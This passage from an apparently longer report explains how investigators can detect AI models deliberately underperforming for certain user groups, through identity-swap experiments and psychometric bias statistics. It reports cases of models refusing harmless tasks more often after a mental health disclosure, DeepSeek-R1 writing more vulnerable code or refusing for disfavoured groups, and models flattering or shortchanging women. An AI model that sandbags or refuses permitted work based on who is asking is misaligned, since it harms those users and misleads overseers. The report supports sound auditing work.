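| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Changing the education level lowered Claude's accuracy by 25 points for the Iranian user and by two points for the American user. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography than with none, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Compared with the no-biography condition, its accuracy dropped by 23 points for the less educated Iranian and by 21 points for the educated American, so most of the loss came from having a biography at all. An investigator who looked only at the drop for the less educated Iranian might have blamed nationality or schooling. The right comparison is therefore between one biography and another.

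Both 2024 studies tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, so the models alone can't explain why the results differ. Vaugrante and colleagues varied only the user's education, and the two example biographies they published are of Americans. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found only a small drop in Claude's performance for American users. Vaugrante and colleagues also let the models reason before answering, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues told them to give only an answer choice. Either difference could have hidden an effect or produced one.

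*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) used McNemar's test to compare answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, between personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 comparisons, five were significant, and only two remained so after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper describes the differences as negligible and mostly random. However, each comparison used only 100 questions, too few for the exact version of McNemar's test to reach significance unless accuracy differs by at least six points. The prompts also assigned the personas to the model ("You are a female") instead of the user, so the result is more about role-play than about how models treat users.

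In two further experiments, Sorokovikova and colleagues gave the persona to the user. In the first, the user answered an MMLU question and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference between men and women was significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. A woman relying on such a model would get less accurate feedback, though it might seem kinder. In the second, users asked what salary to request, and 111 of 400 comparisons between personas showed significant differences. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men. A test that only counted the model's own right answers would have missed both effects.

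Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in these experiments, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They show that a description can change a model's answers a great deal, and that the effect depends heavily on the model, the questions and the exact combination of traits.

### Experiments on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues exactly on the models of 2026. The nearest thing to it is by Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, who tested several models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on AgentHarm. This benchmark gives AI agents harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. Yildirim ran each task with no biography, with a bland one about a project coordinator who likes reading and films, and with the same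 biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." An AI judge scored how fully the agent completed each task. On the harmless versions, where a higher score means better service, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | No biography | Bland biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
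| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |

Much of the drop seems to come from refusals. Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the bland one and 46.0% with the disclosure. In all three models, the bland biography lowered the score more than adding the disclosure did, which supports the same conclusion as the Llama 3 results. Opus's score fell 15 points from the first column to the last, but only six of those points are due to the sentence about mental health.

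Those six points are the better estimate of how differently Opus treats the two users, because only one sentence changed. Yildirim describes the disclosure effects as modest, and some were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5 mini scored about 75% in all three conditions. Disclosing a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect as disclosing a mental health condition.

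The available results for more recent models concern refusals on political questions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9% of such questions when they came with a user biography, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. An older model, Llama 4 Scout, refused the same questions more often when the biography suggested a conservative user. Researchers have done little to test whether the newest models give some users more wrong answers, which would be much harder to notice than refusals.

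### The DeepSeek-R1 result

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 is the experiment most like the chemistry case. The basic instruction to the model was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and CrowdStrike added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions describe who the code is for, not who is typing. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 wordings and sent each combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. An AI judge rated each answer for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

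R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is true in relative terms, but the statistical evidence for it is modest.

Each wording has 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. The plain instruction appears to be one of the 121 wordings, in which case the baseline also rests on 250 answers, of which about 48 were vulnerable. The standard error of the gap is then

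√(0.272 × 0.728/250 + 0.19 × 0.81/250) = 0.0375

or 3.75 percentage points. The gap is 8.2 points, which is about 2.2 standard errors. In a single planned comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But there were 120 wordings to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, three or four would probably differ from it by this much in one direction or the other.

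The 250 answers also come from only 50 tasks, each attempted five times. The gap is about 20 extra vulnerable answers, so four tasks that changed from secure to vulnerable on every attempt could produce it. An effect concentrated in a few tasks might not appear in other programming work. A task-by-task comparison of the two wordings would show how widely the effect is spread, but CrowdStrike's post gives only totals.

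The Tibet prompt adds both a control system and a place to the baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which draws on a Washington Post report, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If both figures come from the same test, adding Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points. That gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. A fairer comparison would be with a control system "based in the USA", which CrowdStrike also tested.

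Other results from the same research are much harder to attribute to chance. Tom's Hardware reports that the rate of flawed code rose from 22.8% to 42.1% when the control system was for the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, but if this left about 100 answers to score, the gap is still about 3.4 standard errors. Chance also can't explain the pattern of refusals. R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always wrote the code. According to the Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, R1 did not refuse outright for any other region or cause.

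The recalculation weakens the Tibet figure but not the broader finding that R1 treats some groups differently. CrowdStrike has the data for a much better test of the effect of mentioning Tibet. Its list of wordings implies that it combined each place or group with 12 contexts, one of them blank. That gives 3,000 answers that mention Tibet and 3,000 that mention no place or group, with the same tasks and contexts in both sets. The standard error of the gap between the two sets would be about one percentage point, before any allowance for repeated tasks, so even a four-point effect would be clear. CrowdStrike's claim of a significant effect for Tibet may rest on such a comparison, but the post doesn't give the combined rates or name the statistical test.

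The judge's mistakes are a smaller worry. If they are equally common under every wording, they make a real gap look smaller. With a 9% error rate on both secure and vulnerable code, a true gap of ten points would appear as about eight. The main risk is that words such as "Tibet" in the code's comments might affect the judge's ratings. Yildirim's judge did not receive the user descriptions, but an investigator should also remove any trace of them from the answers before scoring.

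No independent team appears to have published a replication. CrowdStrike reports similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, but it again used its own tasks and judge, and the smaller model could have inherited the behaviour from R1. R1's weights are public, so another team could repeat the experiment with new tasks.

### Invented users and real ones

Written biographies tend to be caricatures. The less educated non-native speaker in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues is Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who writes in broken English about fishing and his old car. Claude referred to these details in some of its refusals, and in one it told the user that the question seemed to be outside his experience of village life. Few people introduce themselves like this before asking about science. The researchers acknowledge that their generated biographies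 may have exaggerated the results.

More realistic descriptions can reduce this problem. The same researchers adapted the biographies of real PhD students, changing the names, countries and universities. On TruthfulQA, Claude got 81% right for the American man and 79% for the American woman, compared with 76% for the Iranian man and 72% for the Iranian woman. These gaps are much smaller than the one for the less educated Iranian on SciQ, but they are hard to attribute to caricature. Yildirim's method, which adds a single sentence, is even less open to that objection.

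Stating an identity and revealing it through style can also have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on about 2,200 prompts taken from Wikipedia text. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often. When he wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English and did not mention race, refusals fell almost to zero. Testing only the stated identity would have suggested that these models were less helpful to Black users, the opposite of what testing only the dialect would have suggested. Dialect is also harder to swap cleanly, because rewriting the instruction changes the request as well as the apparent user.

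A biography at the top of one prompt also can't imitate what a chatbot with a memory learns over months of conversation. The best reply to this objection so far is to run the experiment in real accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the November midterm elections. Each user sent the same political questions from their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

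The difference between the two answers without memory shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary even when memory is off. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale of partisan slant. With memory on, the answers also moved slightly towards the user's own party. These results are preliminary and measure slant, not accuracy, but they show that an investigator can run a controlled comparison on identities that real people have built up over time and detect quite small effects.

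The same design could test the chemistry case. Volunteers from both groups would send identical chemistry questions with memory on and off, and the investigator would check whether memory lowered accuracy more for the focal group. This check would miss targeting based on information available to the model in both conditions. CITP notes that even with memory disabled, a model can often access the user's full name, general location and usage data. A model that deliberately underperformed because of the user's location would do so whether memory was on or off. To detect this, the investigator would also have to compare the two groups' answers with memory off, which requires no matching on ability because everyone sends the same questions.

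Investigators also have to choose which version of the model to test. CITP argues that audits through a programming interface miss the instructions, tools and personalisation built into the products people actually use. CrowdStrike tested R1's raw weights, which ruled out any effect from DeepSeek's app and let it attribute the behaviour to the model itself. Testing only the weights would miss hidden restrictions like those that Anthropic placed around Fable 5, which were not in the model's weights. Testing both the weights and the product would help to separate their effects, but outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its weights private.

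The swap also works only if the investigator changes the cue that the model reacts to. If the model in the chemistry case reacts to the country of the user's bank card, naming that country in a thousand biographies might have no effect. Records of real use can help. An investigator who found a suspicious gap in them could take the chemistry questions that focal users had sent, remove personal details, and send them again from accounts in both groups. If the gap disappeared, the users' wording or choice of questions would be the likelier cause. If it remained, the investigator could change the focal account's name, location and payment details one at a time until the answers improved.

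## What to match on

Investigators who have only records of real use can't swap identities, so they have to match users, usually on their total scores. But in layout C, the suspected model produced every answer that counts towards those totals. If it withholds help from focal users, it also lowers the scores used to match them with reference users.

Suppose every user brings the model the same 40 types of task, all about equally hard, ten of them in chemistry. Reference users who succeed on 24 of the 40 get 6 of the 10 chemistry tasks right and 18 of the 30 others, which is 60% of each. Suppose also that the model lowers focal users' log-odds of success by 1 on the chemistry tasks and treats them normally on the rest. Focal users who also succeed on 24 average about 4.2 successes in chemistry and 19.8 elsewhere, or 42% and 66%.

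These focal users scored 66% on the ordinary tasks, which shows that they are more skilled than the reference users they are matched with. Their totals are equal only because the model underperformed for them in chemistry. The comparison shows a loss of 18 percentage points in chemistry, but the true loss for users this skilled is 24. It also shows the focal group doing six points better on the ordinary tasks, where the model treated everyone alike.

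Andrich and Hagquist (2012), in *Real and Artificial Differential Item Functioning*, call this second effect artificial DIF. They show that under the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, real DIF favouring one group on some items produces artificial DIF favouring the other group on the remaining items. This happens because the procedure compares people with the same total score, so a person who scores lower than another on some items must score higher on others.

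### Aligning the groups on their average

The one-parameter IRT model shows how large these errors are. It gives every task a discrimination of 1, so a user of ability θ has log-odds θ − b of succeeding on a task of difficulty b. Suppose the AI model lowers focal users' log-odds by 1 on a fraction f of the tasks. Their average log-odds across all tasks then fall by f. An analysis that aligns the groups on their average attributes this drop to lower ability, so it estimates a focal user's ability as θ − f and predicts log-odds of θ − f − b on every task.

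On an affected task, the true log-odds are θ − b − 1. That is 1 − f below the prediction, so the task looks 1 − f logits harder for the focal group. On an untouched task, the true log-odds are θ − b, which is f above the prediction, so the task looks f logits easier. If a positive shift means harder for the focal group, the two shifts are 1 − f and −f:

| Fraction of tasks affected (f) | Shift on affected tasks (1 − f) | Shift on untouched tasks (−f) | Apparent drop in users' ability |
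|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | no such tasks | 1 |

Matching on total scores has almost the same effect. In the 40-task example, where f is 0.25, chemistry looks 0.73 logits harder for matched focal users and the other tasks look 0.26 logits easier.

A logit is 2.35 points on the ETS scale. When f is 0.25, the affected tasks score −1.76, which is large enough for class C, and the untouched ones score 0.59, which is class A. The investigator flags the right tasks but underestimates the harm by a quarter. When f is 0.75, the affected tasks score −0.59 and the untouched ones score 1.76. The investigator would then flag only the untouched tasks and conclude that the model favours the focal group. The company could attribute the remaining gap to focal users being worse at asking. When f is 1, no task stands out.

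The fraction depends on the investigator's choice of tasks as well as on the model. An investigator who suspects sabotage in chemistry might collect only chemistry tasks. If the model underperforms on all of them, f is 1 and a DIF analysis will find nothing. Adding three everyday tasks for each chemistry task lowers f to 0.25.

Humphry and Montuoro (2021), in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, explain why the last row of the table is empty. The Rasch model (also called the one-parameter model) estimates a person's ability as the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. If a group does worse on every item, its ability estimates drop until the two totals match, so the group can't fall short of expectation on every item at once.

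Humphry and Montuoro suggest that this may have misled earlier researchers. In 1987 Drasgow used a more complex IRT model and reported no overall bias in two ACT college admission tests. Several people who read a draft suspected that the method would force the groups' curves to match even if there were real differences. Humphry and Montuoro think the method may have made such bias impossible to find. One of their remedies is to give the same people additional relevant items and use those to help estimate ability. Here, the everyday tasks serve as the additional items.

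### DIF is always relative to other items

More data would not solve the problem at f = 0.75, because two explanations give the same chance of success for every user on every task. The model may be sabotaging focal users by taking away 1 logit on 30 of the 40 tasks. Alternatively, focal users may be 1 logit less skilled, and the model may be favouring them with 1 logit of extra help on the other ten tasks.

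*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) illustrates this with an invented three-item arithmetic test taken by primary and secondary school pupils. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them changes. An analyst could use items 2 and 3 as anchors, assuming that most items have no DIF. Another could use item 1, because it is a plain subtraction that both groups should find easy, whereas items 2 and 3 need rules that primary pupils may not know well. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but if the pass mark is set on the first group's scale, half of the second group pass in one analysis and about 10% in the other.

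Their real example is closer to an identity swap, because only the presentation of the items changed. Two samples of 12-year-olds (424 and 572 children) took the same 15 items from an IQ test, one on a computer and the other on paper. The items' relative difficulties differed between the samples far more than chance would explain. The items fell into roughly three clusters, and relative difficulties within each cluster stayed fairly constant. Any cluster could serve as the anchor, and each choice would make different items appear to have DIF.

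Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, therefore define DIF only for pairs of items. For the model in the table, their test correctly shows that chemistry has become 1 logit harder relative to grammar for focal users, whether f is 0.25 or 0.75. It can't show which of the two changed, and when f is 1, no pair's relative difficulty changes.

### Methods that need no chosen anchors

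Statisticians have developed several methods to use when nobody knows which items are free of DIF. Each uses an assumption about how DIF is spread across the items to select among descriptions that fit the data equally well.

In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the description with the smallest total DIF, measured as the sum of the shifts' absolute sizes. With 40 tasks and f = 0.25, the true description has ten shifts of 1 logit, for a total of 10. The rival description, in which focal users are less skilled and the model helps them on the other 30 tasks, has a total of 30. The method therefore selects the true description and recovers the full loss of 1 logit, which averaging would have reported as 0.75.

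With f = 0.75 the totals are reversed and the method chooses the wrong description. It reports no DIF on the affected tasks and a full logit of favouritism on the others, which is a larger error than averaging makes. In the one-parameter model, the method is guaranteed to work if more than half of the items are clean. If the most discriminating item has twice the discrimination of the least discriminating one, it is enough that more than two thirds are clean. Fewer clean items may be enough if some DIF favours one group and some favours the other, but targeted sandbagging would produce DIF in one direction.

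Halpin considers all the usual ways of choosing anchors flawed and published an alternative, robust scaling, in 2024. According to Wallin and Huang, it treats items with DIF as outliers when putting the two groups on one scale. An item can only be an outlier if most of the others agree with each other, so at f = 0.75 the untouched tasks would probably be the outliers. Approximate invariance lets every item have DIF but assumes that the shifts are small and centred on zero. A loss of 1 logit on three quarters of the tasks breaks that assumption.

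Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, shift one group's item difficulties relative to the other's and use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to find the shift at which a few items have most of the DIF. They compared this with other methods on simulated tests in which all the DIF favoured one group. When 40% of items had DIF, the common practice of starting with all the other items as anchors wrongly flagged up to 25% of the items without DIF. When 60% had DIF of the same size, most methods treated those items as free of DIF.

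They regard the two answers in that last case as equally valid, and scored a method as correct if it found either. That makes sense for a test developer who wants to know which items belong together, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a model harms a group or favours it. However, they also recommend examining the index at every position, because a second peak can reveal another cluster of items that could serve as the anchor. At f = 0.75 an investigator would probably see one peak for each description of the model, and could then ask whether it is more believable that the model withholds chemistry, biology and computer security from people in one country or that it gives them special help with recipes.

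There is good reason to assume that most school exam items function the same way for every group, because experts write and review them carefully. Nobody has checked a suspected model's behaviour towards focal users in this way. The most an investigator can do is make the assumption more plausible by including many tasks that nobody would have a reason to sabotage.

### Matching variables for real users

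Matching on the total score is adequate for a first look at broad records in which suspect tasks are rare. If these tasks make up 5% of the matching score, the analysis underestimates a 1-logit loss by only 0.05 logits.

Matching on the score from the other items, which leaves out only the task under study, hardly reduces the contamination if other tasks are also affected. For one of the ten chemistry tasks, the remaining 39 still include nine from chemistry, so the apparent shift is about 0.77 logits instead of 0.75. Leaving all ten out of the score works much better, because the matching then depends only on tasks on which the model treated everyone alike, so the full loss of 1 logit appears. But the analyst has to suspect chemistry before the analysis begins.

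Purification, which drops flagged items from the matching score and repeats the test, is meant for investigators who don't already suspect particular items. When f is 0.25, a threshold of 1.0 on the ETS scale removes the ten chemistry tasks from the score, and the second round gives the correct shifts of 1 and 0.

When f is 0.75, the same rule removes the ten untouched tasks, so the second round matches people on the 30 sabotaged ones. The sabotaged tasks then appear to have no DIF, and the apparent favouritism on the untouched tasks grows from 0.75 logits to 1. Further rounds would change nothing, and the investigator might mistake this stability for confirmation. When f is 0.5, every task shows a shift of half a logit in one direction or the other, so the rule removes them all.

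Investigators with records from a popular chatbot should purify by the size of the shift rather than its statistical significance. With enough users, the false shift of 0.25 logits on honest tasks would also be significant, and the first round would leave nothing to match on. Purification also makes the final p-values unreliable, as Chen and colleagues point out, because it uses the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the remaining items. An investigator with plenty of data could choose the anchors with half of the users and run the tests on the other half. This would make the p-values more trustworthy but would not correct a wrong choice of anchors at f = 0.75, because both halves would contain the same misleading majority.

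Fixed anchors avoid that mistake if the investigator chooses them by reasoning about motives before looking at the answers. A bad anchor can make clean items look biased. In a five-item example from Wallin and Huang, the focal group has an advantage of 0.6 logits on the fourth item and 0.8 on the fifth, and the first three items are clean. If the analyst uses the fifth as the only anchor, all three clean items look 0.8 logits harder for the focal group. The model fits the data exactly as well as it would with a clean anchor, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the output.

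Using several anchors offers some protection, because an investigator can check whether their relative difficulties are the same in both groups. If the model underperformed for one group on only one of ten anchors, that anchor would stand out, but the check would miss underperformance that affected all ten equally. Anchors from unrelated subjects, such as grammar, travel and cooking, are therefore better than ten kinds of grammar question. More anchors also put the two groups on a common scale more precisely, but each extra anchor is another chance of including a bad one.

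An outside measure of skill is the only candidate that doesn't depend on the suspected model's answers. Volunteers might take a short test, or experts who don't know each user's group might rate how clear the user's requests are. Another company's model could also answer the same requests. Because the measure doesn't fall when the suspected model underperforms, a loss of 1 logit on every task still shows up in full.

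The right skill is hard to measure because success with a chatbot depends on several skills, including knowledge of the subject and command of the language. Wallin and Huang show that matching on a single score can produce apparent DIF even when every item works the same way for both groups. Suppose users in the two groups have equal scores on a general test, but those in the focal group know more chemistry and write weaker English. Even with an honest model, they will do worse than their matches on long word problems and better on short technical ones. Users could instead be matched on their scores with another model, but if that model learned from similar data, it may underperform for focal users in the same way, and matching would then hide part of the underperformance.

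Few companies will have an outside measure for millions of users. An easier substitute is to match users on how well the model performs without information about them. The investigator resends each user's requests in new conversations, without the account details or earlier messages, and counts how often the model succeeds. People who write clearer requests will get higher scores, however the model treats them when it has that information. Spelling or dialect may still reveal the group, in which case the score will partly reflect any underperformance for that group. But once the investigator has both answers to each request, comparing them directly is simpler than matching on the score, and is already a form of identity swap.

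### When the same model answers for both groups

In an identity swap, the same model answers for both users, so there is no legitimate difference in ability to control for. If describing the user as a member of the focal group makes the model worse at everything, that loss is part of what the investigator wants to measure, and matching on the model's scores under each description would remove it from the result.

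Many researchers who apply DIF methods to language models want to separate overall differences in ability from DIF. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, treats different ways of writing a prompt as the groups. It covers five models and 6,005 prompt configurations, and points out that changing the prompt can alter a task's difficulty and the model's capability at the same time. It aims to get stable estimates of capability despite such changes. An investigator of targeted sandbagging, however, is interested in the changes themselves, whether they affect one task or all of them.

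Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to set out layout A in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 61 language model configurations on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. Their IRT model has separate terms for a language's overall difficulty, for how well a particular model copes with that language, and for any extra difficulty a particular request has in that language. If user groups replaced languages, the first two terms would show the overall penalty for the focal group and how much it varies between models, and the third would show DIF.

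To separate these terms, the analysis used as anchors the 40 requests whose behaviour changed least between English and the other languages. It assumed that the shifts on these anchors were close to zero, without fixing them at exactly zero. That assumption would be false if a model underperformed equally on every request, because the anchors would be affected as much as the other requests. The analysis would then have to rely on its remaining assumptions to recover the overall penalty.

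In layout A, the best matching variable is each model's score with no user description, because models differ widely in ability and this score doesn't depend on how the model treats either group. Investigators may not need it to make the groups comparable, since each model answers for both users and can serve as its own match. But they can use it to check whether the gap between users is larger among more capable models, which would be non-uniform DIF. They should use it only to rank the models, not as the baseline for the comparison, because adding a biography can itself lower accuracy, as it did for Llama 3.

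In layout B, where each description counts as a test-taker, matching is not useful. Suppose a model answers 100 equally hard questions under each of many descriptions, with a true success rate of about 80%. Chance alone gives the totals a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. If the true rates differ between descriptions with a standard deviation of 1 point, only 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, of the variance in the totals comes from real differences between descriptions. Two descriptions that scored 76 and 84 would differ by only about half a point, on average, on a repeat of the test.

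Sorting descriptions by such totals can also bring back the false shifts from the table. When a focal description has the same total as a reference description, the match is often due to better luck. If its chemistry answers are worse, its other answers must be better for the totals to agree, and the analysis would show an advantage that doesn't exist.

Repeating each question reduces the noise. Zhang and colleagues simulated answers that depended on a single underlying trait. One dimension accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and over 85% with thirty. But in layout B, a more precise total is a more precise measure of how the description affects the model, so matching on it would remove the effect under investigation.

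Matching is therefore necessary only in layout C, where the investigator can't change who was asking. The best score will usually come from everyday tasks chosen in advance, excluding the suspect subject. The investigator should repeat the analysis with several sets of anchors and report any change in the result, particularly if the favoured group changes. If the investigator can query the model, repeating the same requests with the user's identity swapped will give a clearer answer than any of these scores.

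## Single items or overall scores: where the signal shows

An investigator who puts the same questions to a model under two identities can compare the model's two overall scores or its two success rates on each question. Either comparison alone would miss some kinds of underperformance.

Suppose the investigator has 1,000 questions, each of which the model normally gets right 80% of the time, and asks each one 40 times under each identity. That makes 40,000 answers per identity. If identity makes no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two overall scores is

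√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/40,000) = 0.0028

or 0.28 percentage points.

Now suppose the model sabotages five of the questions for focal users, getting them right only 20% of the time. The focal user's overall score falls by 5 × 60/1,000 = 0.3 points. This is about one standard error, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect it less than one time in five. But the five questions are easy to find. On each, the investigator would expect about 32 right answers out of 40 for the reference user and 8 for the focal user. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in ten million comparisons.

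A model that did slightly worse on everything would give the opposite result. If its success rate for focal users fell from 80% to 78% on every question, the overall gap would be 2 points, or about seven standard errors. On any single question, the investigator would expect 32 right answers for one user and 31 for the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. To reliably detect a 2-point fall on one question while testing 1,000 questions, the investigator would have to ask it about 20,000 times under each identity.

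Between these extremes, both comparisons can fail. Suppose 50 of the questions are about chemistry, and the model's success rate for the focal user falls from 80% to 70% on only those questions. The overall gap is half a point, which is not significant, and the gap on each chemistry question is about one standard error. But across all 50 chemistry questions, the reference user gets 1,600 right answers out of 2,000 and the focal user gets 1,400, a gap of more than seven standard errors.

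The table shows the expected gaps in standard errors, assuming that the five sabotaged questions are all in chemistry:

| Fall in success rate for focal users | One affected question | All 50 chemistry questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 20% on 5 questions | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% to 70% on 50 questions | 1.0 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% to 78% on all 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.9 |

The more comparisons an investigator makes, the larger a gap must be to count as significant. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5%, the gap must exceed about 2.0 standard errors for a single overall comparison, 3.0 for 20 subjects of 50 questions each, and 4.1 for 1,000 separate questions. The investigator can run all three kinds of test by splitting the 5% equally among them. This raises the thresholds only to 2.4, 3.3 and 4.3, and the largest gap in each row is still well above its threshold.

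Repeating questions doesn't help if the affected ones are not in the test. If a model sabotages one question in 200, a test of 100 randomly chosen questions has about a 60% chance of containing no sabotaged questions.

### Bundles of items chosen in advance

A bundle is a group of items tested together. The investigator must choose it before looking at the answers, because even with an honest model, the 50 questions out of 1,000 that looked worst for the focal user would show an average gap of about 18 points by chance.

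Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, give the example of a mathematics test whose word problems demand too much English. Each problem might put second-language speakers at only a slight disadvantage, so testing one item at a time could miss all of them, even after allowing for the number of tests, but together they could bias the whole test. A company that wanted to weaken its model's chemistry performance for users in one country without attracting attention would probably aim for this pattern of small disadvantages across many questions.

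With an identity swap, testing a bundle takes only the arithmetic above. Shealy and Stout's procedure is for records of real people, who differ in ability. They named the standard version SIBTEST, for simultaneous item bias test, in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences* (1993). It works like this:

1. Divide the tasks into the suspect bundle and a set of matching tasks, which the analyst assumes are free of DIF.
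2. Sort users by their scores on the matching tasks.
3. At each score, subtract the focal group's average number of right answers in the bundle from the reference group's.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each by the share of users with that score. The result is called β (beta).
5. Divide β by its standard error. If there is no bias, the result follows a standard normal distribution.

In a hypothetical bundle of ten chemistry tasks, focal users with low, middle and high matching scores get 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 fewer tasks right than matched reference users. The three bands contain 30%, 50% and 20% of all users, so β = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.63. On average, focal users get 0.63 fewer of the ten tasks right, or about 0.06 per task. Shealy and Stout suggest that a β between 0.05 and 0.1 on one item is moderate, so no single task here would look alarming.

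Step 3 needs a correction when the groups differ in average ability. Any score is partly luck, so people's true levels tend to be closer to their own group's average than their scores are. Suppose there are 30 matching tasks, the reference group averages 20 and the focal group 15, and 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in skill. For reference users who score 18, the best estimate of their true level is 20 + 0.8 × (18 − 20) = 18.4. For focal users with the same score, it is 15 + 0.8 × (18 − 15) = 17.4, one point lower. If each extra point of true level comes with 0.3 more correct chemistry answers, a gap of 0.3 would appear even with an honest model. SIBTEST therefore adjusts each group's chemistry average to what it would be at the midpoint, a true level of 17.9, before subtracting.

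The correction works less well for bundles than for single items. In *A Differential Response Functioning Framework for Understanding Item, Bundle, and Test Bias*, Chalmers (2016) simulated tests with no DIF in any item, on which a procedure should falsely flag DIF 5% of the time. SIBTEST's false-positive rate averaged 7.3% for bundles of three items, 7.8% for bundles of five, and 10.2% for bundles containing every item not used for matching. The rate was highest when there were only five matching items and the groups differed in ability.

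Matching people on items that had DIF was far more damaging. In a 20-item test taken by 2,700 people in two groups of unequal ability, five such items led SIBTEST to flag five-item bundles without DIF 95% of the time. Lengthening the test to 40 items, with the same five DIF items, reduced this to 36%.

SIBTEST, like Mantel-Haenszel, can miss non-uniform DIF, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in step 4. Cichrová and colleagues describe a variant, crossing SIBTEST, which estimates the score at which the favoured group changes and reverses the sign of the gaps on one side of it. Chalmers considers this hard to extend to bundles, because a bundle's combined results may change direction more than once.

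### How small effects add up or cancel

A bundle can be as large as the whole test. If two equally able people from different groups can expect different total scores, the test has differential test functioning. Small DIF effects in the same direction add up in the total score, which testers call amplification. Effects in opposite directions can cancel each other out.

Adding unbiased items to a total score doesn't change the expected gap in right answers between equally able groups, but it makes the gap harder to detect. In one of Chalmers's examples, reference test-takers one unit above average ability can expect 2.11 right answers on three biased items, while equally able focal test-takers can expect 1.94. On the full test of 20 items, the figures are 14.02 and 13.85. The gap is 0.17 both times, but the full test also includes the chance variation from 17 more items.

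Researchers measure the total effect of differential item functioning (DIF) in two ways, signed and unsigned. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* used both on a test with a top score of 140. The signed measure, which can range from −140 to +140, shows whether one group consistently scores higher. The unsigned measure runs from 0 to 140 and counts differences in either direction. The choice of measure can determine whether an analyst detects DIF. Chalmers simulated two groups of 450 people answering bundles of three items on which the favoured group changed with ability. A signed test detected the DIF 15% of the time and an unsigned test 78%.

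The study *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* also uses a measure between the two. It lets gaps on different items cancel within one person's score, but does not let one person's gain cancel another's loss. The study says this reflects the true effect of DIF on people's scores. That is sensible for a questionnaire, because clinicians act on the score.

A test for targeted sandbagging needs a measure that doesn't let better answers on some questions cancel out worse answers on others. If a model scored 20 points lower for focal users on chemistry and 20 points higher on recipes, its overall scores for the two groups could be equal, but the better recipes wouldn't help someone who had asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

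However, unsigned measures are never zero in practice. In the design with 1,000 questions and 40 repeats, even an honest model would show an average gap, ignoring direction, of about 7 points per question. The investigator has to compare the observed average with what chance produces, for example by shuffling the identity labels on each question's answers many times and recalculating the average each time.

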